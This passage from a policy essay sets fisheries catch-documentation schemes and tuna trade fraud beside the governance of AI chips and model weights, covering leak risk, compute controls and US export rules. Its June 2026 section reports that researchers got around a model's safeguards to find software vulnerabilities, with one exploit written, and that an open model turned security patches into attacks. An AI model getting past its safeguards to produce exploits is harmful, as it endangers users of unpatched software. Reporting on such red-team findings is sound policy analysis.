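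*The 2018 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Trade Scandal* (Hosch, 2019), a review paid for by WWF, examines the scheme that requires a document to travel with Atlantic bluefin. Fisheries commissions were running two other such schemes at the time, for southern bluefin and Antarctic toothfish. The Atlantic commission adopted its scheme in 2007, when fleets were catching about twice the limit. Atlantic bluefin is worth nearly $1 billion a year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Huge Fishing Bust Exposes Weaknesses in Bluefin Tuna Management* (2018).

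### How one bluefin passes through the scheme

Suppose a Tunisian purse seiner catches a bluefin in the Mediterranean and sells it alive to a farm in Malta. The farm fattens it for several months and kills it, and a processing ship freezes the meat. A South Korean company buys the meat and resells it to Japan. Under the current rules of ICCAT, the Atlantic commission, the paperwork would go as follows.

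| Step | Who fills in the document | Which government validates it | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Captain of the purse seiner | Tunisia | Details are accurate; catch is within the vessel's and the country's quotas |
| Sale of the live fish | Captain of the purse seiner | Tunisia | Capture section is complete |
| Transfer to a towing cage | Captain of the purse seiner | None | No government check |
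| Arrival at the farm | Farm operator | Malta | Earlier sections are complete |
| Harvest | Farm operator | Malta | Earlier sections are complete |
| Freezing on board | Captain of the processing ship | None | No government check |
| Export to South Korea | Exporter | Malta | Type and weight of product |
| Re-export to Japan | South Korean company | South Korea | Fish is all or part of what the company imported |
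| Final import | Importer signs | Japan examines the papers | Documents are valid; officers may also inspect the fish |

The first check connects the document to the catch limit. Tunisia may validate a catch only while its running total is within its quota. Once the quota is used up, any further catch should get no valid document, and no member should let it in.

Before the fish leaves Malta, the only governments that validate the document are Tunisia and Malta, whose companies earn money from the sale. The main outside check is an observer from the commission's regional programme, who signs at the farm when the fish arrives and again at harvest. South Korea and Japan must examine the papers when the fish reaches them, hold the consignment until they have finished, and ban the sale if they find the document invalid.

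The document rules have several exemptions. Fish need no validation if the flag state has tagged all the bluefin available for sale. A catch of less than a tonne, or of fewer than three fish, may travel within the country for up to a week with just a logbook page or sales note. Heads, eyes, roe, guts and tails need no document.

### How the mass-balance check works, and where it fails

A signature shows that an official approved a figure, but the figure may still be wrong. A mass-balance check compares the amount of fish entering a supply chain with the amount leaving it. If more comes out than could have gone in, somebody has added undeclared fish.

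For a farm, the calculation has to allow for growth and for the parts that processors throw away:

*whole weight put in the cage × growth = product weight sold × conversion factor*

A conversion factor turns the weight of a product back into the weight of whole fish. *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean* (Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila, 2013) lists the commission's factors as 1.67 for fillets and 1.25 for "dressed" fish, which are gutted and partly beheaded. Suppose a farm's documents show 100 tonnes going into a cage and the fish grow by 20 percent. The farm should have 120 tonnes of whole fish, enough for about 72 tonnes of fillets. If it exports 90 tonnes of fillets, which take about 150 tonnes of whole fish to produce, about 30 tonnes of whole fish came from somewhere else.

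Fattening makes it hard to prove that a farm has added illegal fish. Gagern and colleagues considered weight gains of 15 to 30 percent plausible for most farms. If the true figure is 15 percent and inspectors have to accept anything up to 30, a farm can add 15 tonnes of illegal fish for every 100 tonnes it declared. Croatian farms take smaller fish and keep them longer, so their fish may double or triple in weight, which makes it possible to hide much more illegal fish.

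Processing causes similar trouble, because an exporter who describes 72 tonnes of fillets as dressed fish makes them appear to come from 90 tonnes of whole fish instead of 120. In Japan's import statistics for 2005 to 2011, about 35 percent of the imported bluefin by weight was listed only as "fresh" or "frozen", with no description of the cut.

Counting the fish would avoid the growth problem, because fattening doesn't change the number of fish. The document records numbers as well as weights, and farms film the fish as they swim from one cage to another. But Hosch found that the rules did not require the film to show an empty net at the end, according to the trade news site SeafoodSource. A crew could stop filming halfway and move the rest of the fish unrecorded, and an observer on deck would be unlikely to notice.

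The check also fails when fish passes through a country that does not report its trade. Gagern and colleagues cite a WWF estimate that about 18,700 tonnes of bluefin (live weight) passed through Panama between 2000 and 2010 without anyone reporting it to the commission. Catch documents did not yet exist for most of that period, but they would have failed too, because nobody could compare what entered Panama with what left. The commission therefore asks non-members that trade in bluefin to take part. ICCAT's *Bluefin Tuna Catch Documentation Scheme*, a public register, lists officials or agencies that can validate documents in more than a dozen places outside the commission, including Australia, Thailand and Viet Nam.

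### Did the paper scheme reduce illegal catch?

In the early years, much of the information never reached the commission. By November 2010, its database still lacked "crucial information" for 75 percent of the purse-seine catches of 2008 and 2009, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *An Electronic Bluefin Catch Document System*. A missing weight or cage number may be enough to prevent a mass-balance check, and most purse-seine catches went to farms, where the check mattered most. The gaps do not mean that three-quarters of the catch was illegal or had no papers.

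Japan nevertheless used the documents to good effect. By late 2009 its officials had refused more than 3,500 tonnes of bluefin, about a sixth of its yearly bluefin imports, mostly from farms in European Union countries. Some shipments had incomplete papers. Others came from farms that had sold more fish than they had put in their cages, or whose fish had supposedly grown at biologically impossible rates. A European Union delegation went to Tokyo in mid-2010 to negotiate, and Japan eventually released most of the fish. Hosch nonetheless sees the refusals as a turning point, because sellers could no longer assume that their biggest customer would accept anything.

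How much illegal fishing continued is disputed. The Atlantic commission's scientists thought that catches above the limit had become negligible after 2007. Gagern and colleagues tested this with customs records from 25 countries, in a study funded by Pew. Their preferred calculation had five steps:

1. They compared what each exporter and importer had reported for the same trade. When the figures differed, they used the larger one.
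2. They multiplied the product weight by 1.45 to estimate the weight of whole fish.
3. France, Italy and Spain sell the same fish to one another, so adding up their imports would count some of it twice. The researchers replaced those imports with an estimate of consumption, equal to 10 percent of imports by Japan, South Korea and the United States.
4. They removed the weight that the fish had gained on farms.
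5. They matched sales to the years in which boats had probably caught the fish, and added recreational catches.

The result was a catch 57 percent above the limits for 2008 to 2011. The paper also gives a figure of 44 percent, for 2005 to 2011 in its abstract but for 2005 to 2007 in its results section. Catches fell over the period, but the limits fell faster, so the percentage rose.

The result depends largely on the first step, choosing which figures to use. Across all the assumptions the researchers tried, the larger figure gives an excess over the limits of 46 to 84 percent for 2008 to 2011, and the average of the two figures gives an excess of 2 to 29 percent. Import records alone give results from 11 percent below the limits to 11 percent above them.

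Gagern and colleagues preferred the larger figure because exporters who are over quota have a reason to report less than they sell. This is fair, but their method can count a cargo twice if it leaves in one quarter and arrives in the next. None of the three versions can detect smuggled or mislabelled fish, such as the 40 tonnes of bluefin shipped from Italy to Spain as yellowfin in 2012. The study gives good reason to doubt that illegal catch had become negligible, but 57 percent is a weak estimate of its size.

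### Operation Tarantelo

The clearest evidence that people were evading the scheme came from a food-poisoning investigation. In September 2017 several people in Spain fell ill after eating tuna. Health officials in Andalusia passed the case to the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force, which worked with Europol and police in France, Italy, Malta and Portugal on what became known as Operation Tarantelo. Spanish officials arrested 79 people in June 2018, National Geographic reported, and police seized more than 80 tonnes of fish.

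Investigators estimated that the network sold about 2,500 tonnes a year, worth some €23 million. The tonnage equalled 15 percent of the declared catch from the whole eastern stock in 2017, or almost 19 percent of the European Union's quota. Hosch guessed that illegal catch linked to the EU came to 40 or 50 percent of its quota, because other countries had black markets too.

According to FiskerForum, a trade news site, some of this fish entered Spain from Maltese waters with documents that belonged to legal catches and authorised farms. Smugglers brought in other fish with no documents, in hidden truck compartments or on pleasure boats that landed at night. Hosch also thought traders may have used one document for two loads sent by different routes. The document did not identify the truck or flight, so an inspector who saw one load could not tell whether the same document had already covered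 another.

These details come mainly from press reports of a leaked police document, and court cases were still ongoing when Hosch wrote in 2019. By then, Malta had suspended its director general of fisheries over apparent collusion with a company in the trade. If the collusion was real, part of the government responsible for validating the farms' documents was helping to undermine those documents.

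Fish with papers, including false ones, sold for about €10.50 a kilogram, and fish without papers sold for €8.50. Buyers were therefore treating undocumented fish as riskier, which is what the scheme was designed to achieve. But criminals could gain €2 a kilogram by misusing a document, and smuggling was still profitable at the lower price.

### What the electronic version fixed

Operation Tarantelo happened after the commission had replaced paper documents with an electronic system. Governments began moving to it in 2016, and its use is now mandatory. Operators enter each catch, transfer and sale in a central database, where officials validate them. This makes forms harder to forge, and importers no longer have to wait for copies by post.

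Hosch mainly criticizes the commission for putting a paper form on a screen without redesigning it. When a company sells fish domestically, the system does not record the first buyer, SeafoodSource reported. A trader with illegal tuna in a cold store can therefore claim that a copy of somebody else's document covers it, and an inspector has to search sales records to disprove that. A farm could also sell fish in its own country and then use the same document to export illegal fish. At the time, the database was closed to outside researchers and even to inspectors on the commission's joint missions.

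ICCAT's *Report on the First Meeting of the Standing Catch Document Scheme Working Group* (2026) shows the commission's slow progress on these gaps. In February 2026 members approved a new section for fish processed at sea. A proposal to record the means of transport and the departure and arrival dates, which might expose a document used twice, was on hold pending talks between the European Union and Türkiye. Japan wanted the system to calculate growth rates for each country's cages so that its officials could spot impossible ones. The contractor had received the requirements in May 2023 and said this was feasible, but members left the request open.

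The software will soon be obsolete. A study of how to replace it and whether to include other species was due to cost €170,000, about €20,000 more than the commission expected to have left in the relevant budget. The secretariat promised to look for the money.

Relying on one electronic system also means that a fault can interrupt fishing. The fault log in ICCAT's *Electronic Bluefin Tuna Catch Document Programme (eBCD)* records that the system stopped recognising many farms in May 2026. Crews could not complete the sale section of the catch document, so purse seiners could not separate from the towing vessels and return to fishing. Officials allowed paper documents until the next day.

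Better cameras may do more than better forms to keep out illegal catch. The commission has tested software that automatically counts and measures fish in underwater video as they first leave the net, and a progress report to members in 2025 was very positive, according to ICCAT's *Report of the 18th Meeting of the Working Group on Integrated Monitoring Measures* (2025). The European Union called the processing ships a critical point and wanted an observer or cameras on each one, but Japan replied that the authorities in charge of the farms should be responsible for preventing illegal fishing there.

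### Southern bluefin tags

The southern bluefin commission introduced catch documents in 2010, a few years after the market review found the large hidden catch. When crews or farm workers kill a fish, they attach a numbered plastic tag to it and record its length and weight. Officials must still validate the documents, whereas in the Atlantic tags can replace validation.

Tags make it harder to use one document for two loads, because two fish should not have the same tag number. They are less useful once a processor has cut up the fish and removed the tag. They also cannot show how many fish a farm received, because workers tag the fish only when they kill them.

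It is hard to say how much illegal catch the tags have prevented. The commission hired a consultant to update the market calculation used in 2006, but Clarke (2022), in *Verification of All Members' Catch through Monitoring of Southern Bluefin Tuna Product Distribution*, concluded that the results would not be reliable. The calculation still used several important values from 2006, although traders had since moved to other sales channels. When Clarke varied the assumptions by realistic amounts, the estimated catch changed by up to 2,000 tonnes in one test and 5,000 in another. Members report catching about 19,000 tonnes a year, so the calculation could miss a substantial unreported catch.

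The stock's recovery suggests that any remaining hidden catch is far smaller than it was before 2006, but Japan's quota cut may explain much of that.

### Antarctic toothfish

Toothfish is the best case for catch documents. The commission for Antarctic marine life (CCAMLR) started its scheme in 2000, when illegal fishing seriously threatened the stocks. The flag state has to confirm each landing, and a port official has to check the fish and sign the document. A captain with a lenient flag state therefore still has to satisfy a second government before selling any of the catch.

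Most of the fish went to a few wealthy markets, including the United States and Japan, which required the document. Documented fish sold for more, so legal operators had a reason to support the scheme, and crews without the document earned less for the same voyage.

CCAMLR estimated the illegal catch at more than 30,000 tonnes in the 1996–97 season, and by the mid-2000s it had fallen to a few thousand. The documents can explain at most part of this fall, because much of it came before they existed. Australia and France were also arresting vessels around their southern islands, and some grounds had fewer fish left. The documents probably helped to keep illegal catches down by making them less profitable. They did not close every market, as the blacklisted *Kunlun*'s mislabelled catch in Thailand showed.

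### What makes a scheme work?

Catch documents work better when the fish has few end markets. Japan took about 80 percent of the bluefin imports that Gagern and colleagues studied, so one country's customs officers could check most of the trade. That advantage is shrinking as Europeans eat more bluefin. The value of fresh bluefin imports into European Union countries rose from €12 million in 2012 to €30 million in 2016, according to figures that Hosch cites. The rules treat sales between EU countries as domestic trade, with no routine customs checks at the borders, so a growing share of the catch may never be checked by a sceptical importer. The fish still needs a document, though, and exports to Japan still face checks there, so Hosch went too far in telling SeafoodSource that a strong European market makes the system "useless".

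Someone other than the seller's government also needs to check the fish. Port officials and importing countries have less reason than the flag state to overlook illegal catch, but they have interests too, since ports want business and importers want fish. The toothfish scheme therefore requires both the flag state and the port state to approve a landing.

The system should match quantities automatically. In the design Hosch recommends, a central register subtracts each sale from the seller's balance. A trader who had bought 10 tonnes and sold 10 could not sell another tonne on the same document. This requires the system to record every buyer, including the first domestic one. It would not detect fish that entered a cage unrecorded, so the first count still has to be accurate.

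Finally, importing countries have to refuse fish when the figures do not match. Japan had the information to do this in 2009 and did, but then released most of the fish under diplomatic pressure. If importers give in too often, sellers learn that bad paperwork only delays a sale.

These conditions will be harder to meet for other tuna. The Atlantic commission is considering electronic documents for bigeye and swordfish, although Japan and the United States would rather begin with one species. Members were due to have a plan by their November 2026 meeting, but Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF said beforehand that members would miss the deadline, and asked for adoption in 2027. The groups also want members to consider yellowfin. Much of that catch is canned, and a cannery may mix fish from several vessels in one batch, so officials would have to match the cannery's total purchases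 against its total output.

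## Which features of fish do model weights and compute share?

AI chips are more like fishing vessels than fish, and renting chips is like chartering a vessel. Model weights are unlike both fish and vessels because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. One leak of a model's weights can therefore undo the precautions of everyone else who holds them, whereas a fish stock can survive a little cheating on catch limits.

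| Feature | Tuna | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one user's gain leave less for others? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost of one more | Free while the stock breeds, up to a limit | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing |
| Can a loss be reversed? | Often, over years or decades | Partly, because chips go out of date | No, but the model goes out of date |
| How visible is use? | Satellites can follow many vessels, but crews can hide catches | Large data centres are easy to see, but the work inside them is not | Private use of a copy leaves little trace |
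| Producers and end markets | Fleets from many countries; a few rich markets for the most valuable species | One main manufacturer; buyers in many countries | A few leading developers; users everywhere |
| Who bears the harm? | Mainly the fleets and coastal communities that depend on the stock | Depends on what the user runs | Possibly anyone, including people in countries with no AI industry |

Governments limit tuna fishing so that fleets will have tuna to catch later. They restrict chips and model weights to keep others from using them for cyberattacks, weapons or military advantage. The shared resource at risk is therefore safety from such uses, and chips and weights are more like fishing gear than fish.

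### AI as a commons

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that free-riding herders will ruin any unregulated pasture they share. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that many communities had avoided this "tragedy of the commons". Some had managed inshore fisheries, forests or irrigation systems for centuries under their own rules, usually with clear boundaries, monitoring, and penalties that matched the offence.

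*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's work to AI. Compute is the most clearly rival of the resources compared here, meaning one person's use leaves less for others. But it is easy to meter and withhold, whereas it is hard to stop anyone from catching tuna on the high seas. Released weights are not rival, but Garrido-Merchán still counts them as a commons because somebody has to host, document and maintain them.

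*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University working paper, warned that ungoverned AI risked a tragedy of the commons. The phrase suits compute and electricity better than weights, because copying a file doesn't use it up.

Garrido-Merchán also has a different aim from governments that restrict exports. The article explores how communities could share compute and models, where free-riding means using a shared model without helping to maintain it. Critics whom Garrido-Merchán cites call it "openwashing" when a company publishes weights but keeps the chips and training data, so power stays concentrated. That concentration helps a government worried about misuse, because somebody who downloads a very large model still needs many chips to run it at scale.

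Ostrom's evidence came mostly from small communities. Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* acknowledges this but argues that her ideas still apply to high-seas fishing, partly because local people can help with monitoring. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) used game theory to model cooperation on responsible AI research and found that small, decentralised groups may help sustain it, although even they can fail. The leading AI developers are few enough to form such a group, but they compete for customers and their governments compete for military advantage.

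### Chips as vessels

The supply of chips is far more concentrated than the supply of fishing vessels. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia's chips supplied more than 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because of US controls, accounted for about 6 percent of chips in 2025.

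Shipyards in many countries can build a longliner, so no small group of governments could control the world's fishing fleet by regulating shipbuilders. Catch documents worked best near the final buyer, but controls on chips are most likely to work near the factory.

Chips also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI found that developers typically published the last leading model trained on a given chip about four years after the chip's release. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips more than two years old supply about a sixth of all the computing power sold so far. A government that controls new sales can therefore affect most of the world's compute within a few years, even if it never recovers the chips that have already been diverted.

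### Rented compute as chartering

A company can charter a fishing vessel that someone else owns, so the owner listed in the vessel register may not be the one deciding where to fish. Data on chips have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the world's AI chips but not who uses them, and most leading developers do not own the chips they use.

Counting a data centre's chips also does not show what they are being used for. Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Most large clusters were therefore doing other work, and an inspector outside the building could not easily tell which clusters the three companies were using.

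Rented chips are in one way harder to control than a chartered vessel, because the vessel has to bring its catch to port, where an official can weigh it, while the results of a computation leave over a network. But the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes, which a shipowner cannot do to a crew at sea.

### Why one leak matters more than one percent of overcatch

If ten fleets share a catch limit of 20,000 tonnes and each exceeds its share by 1 percent, together they catch 200 tonnes over the limit. Scientists could allow for the excess when they set the next limit, and its effect on the stock would probably be too small to measure.

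Now suppose ten organisations hold the weights of equally capable models, and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping its file secure for a year. Over five years there are 50 chances for something to go wrong:

*chance that nothing leaks = 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61*

The chance of at least one leak is therefore 39 percent, and one leak is enough to supply everybody. That figure depends heavily on how many organisations hold such files and how secure each one is.

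| Number of holders | Chance of no leak in five years if each is 99% secure per year | If each is 99.9% secure per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 61% | 95% |
| 30 | 22% | 86% |

The security levels are illustrative, and the calculation treats each leak as an independent event. If several holders used the same faulty software, leaks would tend to happen together, and the chance of no leaks would be higher. That chance would be lower if a thief went from one holder to the next looking for the easiest target.

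The harm from a leak also depends on how soon outsiders would have obtained a similar model anyway. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If that gap persists, someone who steals today's best model gets it about four months before an open-weight model matches it. Keeping weights secret mostly delays outsiders' access to a similar model, whereas restraint in a fishery can rebuild a stock for decades.

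### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that the usual account of free-riding depends on how people's efforts combine. In most models of shared benefits, only the total effort matters. Hirshleifer also considered cases where the result depends on the smallest effort or on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city wall. Total effort matters if everyone works to strengthen one wall, but the smallest effort matters if each person builds a separate stretch and attackers can climb over the lowest.

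Suppose three organisations value security differently. On its own, the first would spend $100 million a year on it, the second $60 million and the third $10 million. If each one's protection depends on the total effort of all three, the first still spends $100 million and the other two free-ride completely, spending nothing because they already have more protection than they would have paid for.

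When protection depends on the weakest link, no organisation gains by spending more than the least careful one, so each spends at most $10 million. Each may spend even less if it expects the others to. But the third organisation can no longer rely on the first, because any cut in its own spending lowers its protection. Hirshleifer accordingly found that people underprovide much less in weakest-link cases than when protection depends on total effort. In Varian's model, identical participants can reach the best level of effort for the group without outside pressure.

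Participants differ, and in a pure weakest-link problem the one that cares least about security, or finds it most expensive, sets the level for all. Every holder's security affects the odds of a leak, so leaks don't fit that description exactly, but the weakest holder matters most. Suppose nine holders each have a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding a leak in a given year, and a tenth has a 90 percent chance. The chance of no leak in five years is then 56 percent. Making the other nine perfectly secure would raise it only to 59 percent, while bringing the tenth up to 99 percent would raise it to 91 percent.

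Governments face a similar problem in eradicating polio, an example used by the economist Scott Barrett, because eradication succeeds only if every country takes part. This gives each country a reason to support the development and stability of the others, as Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* By the same reasoning, a well-protected AI company could gain more by helping a careless rival with its security than by adding to its own.

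Weakest-link problems also reverse one lesson from fisheries. A tuna commission can give a newcomer a small quota in return for obeying the rules, and the stock may be better off. A government that gave a newcomer a copy of advanced weights in return for cooperation would create another place from which they could leak. Access to the model over a network would be a safer incentive, because the weights would stay where they were.

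Hirshleifer's encouraging result applies only if every holder wants to keep the weights secret, and a developer that publishes them to attract users does not. Holders may also hide how much security costs them. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, by Barbieri and Malueg, shows that even the best outcome is then inefficient. Some safety work also depends on total effort. For example, published research on making models safer helps companies that did not pay for it, so they have a reason to leave the work to others.

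### Few leading developers

Cooperation is easier among fewer parties, and the most advanced AI comes from very few countries. In the fisheries model by Pintassilgo and colleagues, agreements were always stable between two states and never stable among ten. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

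That model does not include a country that fears its rival's success. If Japan catches more tuna, Australia may lose income. If China develops better military AI, the United States may feel less safe even if its own AI is also improving, and China may feel the same about American AI. Japan and Australia can both gain from a larger fish stock, but the United States and China cannot both gain a military lead over each other. They share an interest in restraint only where they fear the same thing, such as an attack by a third party or an AI system that neither can control.

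### The falling cost of capability

The number of developers may not stay small, because a given level of AI performance gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using AI at a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

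Those figures are for running a model. Training also gets cheaper, because researchers find methods that need less compute and manufacturers sell better chips. Estimates of the gain from better methods range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

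Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. At the lowest estimate of how fast methods improve, the cost of training an equally capable model falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5, each year. It would be $22 million after one year, $5 million after two and about $1.1 million after three. At the highest estimate, it would fall to $1.1 million after one year. Fishing fleets also become more efficient, but more slowly.

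Regulators that set rules for models trained above a compute threshold would have to keep lowering it. They would then have to monitor many more clusters, including small ones that are easy to hide. *The Closing Window* argues that controls based on compute would probably no longer be feasible if somebody could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card.

Developers can also improve a finished model without another large training run. They can let it use more compute to produce each answer, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as the main way of producing new capabilities today. Or they can train it further on a specialised task, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

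Restricting chips might slow the search for better methods, since researchers need compute for their experiments. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps would slow it dramatically. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls seem to have limited the compute available to Chinese companies, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek has developed highly competitive open-weight models.

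Controls may nevertheless keep a rival behind. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer short of chips can match last year's best model and still trail this year's. The falling cost is a much bigger problem for a government that wants to stop everyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability than for one that wants to stay ahead.

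### No agreed measure of the stock

Fisheries scientists disagree about how many tuna there are, but they agree on what to count, while AI has no agreed unit. Officials could measure the number of chips, the calculations used in training, or scores on tests, and each would give a different result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists revised methods for measuring both model capabilities and the capacity to run models, all published in November 2026. By the new measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

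Legal thresholds most often use training compute because it is relatively easy to calculate. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) cites researchers who call it a category error to equate training compute with the ability to reason. Compute can still be a useful warning sign, much as a vessel's size gives some idea of how much it can catch. But it would be a poor basis for national shares, because two countries with the same allowance could have very different capabilities.

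### Does restraint benefit everyone?

Fishing states argue about their shares of the catch, but nearly all of them want more tuna in the sea, and there is no such agreement about AI. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating a ban on therapeutic cloning as a benefit to everyone, when many people had no informed opinion on it and cloning might help some of them. Anomaly distinguishes outcomes people already want from those they should want according to a moral theory. The same objection applies to a limit on advanced AI, since a country that hopes to use AI for medicine or economic growth may see the limit mainly as a loss.

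People who worry about AI also disagree on whether its spread is dangerous. As *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains, pessimists think a single misaligned system, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. Optimists think well-behaved systems can defend against harmful ones, so wider access may make everyone safer. In Hirshleifer's terms, pessimists see safety as a weakest-link problem, while optimists think it depends on total effort.

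Whether well-behaved copies of a model can offset a misused one may depend on the danger. If a model could guide one person through making a biological weapon, many well-behaved copies elsewhere might not prevent the attack. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but the fixes help only if they reach users in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop.

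## Can model weights be kept within a border?

As of December 2026, the United States has no export rule specific to model weights. The government issued one in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. For eighteen days in June 2026, it also required a licence before any foreigner could use two models made by Anthropic, a leading US developer. A licence restrains only companies that answer to the government issuing it. AI capabilities also cross borders when developers abroad publish their weights, thieves copy a weights file, or a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

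### The 2025 rule on closed weights

US export controls apply to technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026), so they can cover a computer file. In 2024 NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting future ones if the risks sufficiently outweighed the benefits.

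The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, restricted closed models but not open ones. Developers needed a licence to export closed weights trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. That threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the rule affected no existing model.

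Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could receive the weights without a licence. They had to store the weights in a facility that met specified security standards, outside China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials would normally refuse a licence to a company headquartered outside the United States and the partner countries. The headquarters test also applied to a company's ultimate parent, so a Chinese developer could not qualify by opening a subsidiary in Japan. Tuna commissions have been slow to check who controls a vessel's registered owner.

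The rule even covered weights that foreigners trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. This was like a government claiming authority over the catch of every vessel built with its country's technology.

Open weights needed no licence, and neither did a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model. The aim was apparently to control only what outsiders could not already download. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

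Companies that trained an open model further and kept the result private needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the combined total for the original and extra training. If the open model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add about 6.7 × 10^25, a third of the original amount, before it needed a licence. Further training on a specialised task usually takes far less than that, so most companies would not have needed one.

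The exemption let a US developer publish its best weights for the whole world without a licence, but sending the same weights to one Indian company required a licence that officials would normally refuse. Developers with the strongest models make money by keeping the weights private, so few would have published them, and the rule mostly required what they already wanted to do.

Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, which left companies to weigh the risks of non-compliance themselves, as the law firm Pillsbury reports. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the department removed most of it, including the class for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The official notice, the Bureau of Industry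 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says the rule "has never been enforced". The new regulations cover chips and rented compute but do not replace the weights class, so the security standards for storing exported weights no longer serve a purpose.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anybody could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, solely to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

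The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for both models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

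The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says that no earlier government letter had used these legal grounds to cover every foreigner in the world.

Treating the use of a model over a network as an export was also new. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power.

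The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June, a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

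By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing and faster warnings when someone finds a serious way around the safeguards.

Anthropic disputes how dangerous the finding was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The eight included several older Anthropic models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers with access to the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the order withheld from foreigners something they could already get elsewhere, including from a company outside US control.

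One customer, a US company with developers in Canada called Legion LegalTech, sued the government over the order in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never answered that question, so the department could issue a similar order again.

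US federal oversight of new models is mainly voluntary for now. The White House completed a review framework in August 2026 but did not plan to publish it. According to a leak reported in *The White House sets open weights free*, from the newsletter Tech Brew, the framework leaves out open-weight models.

### China's draft export list

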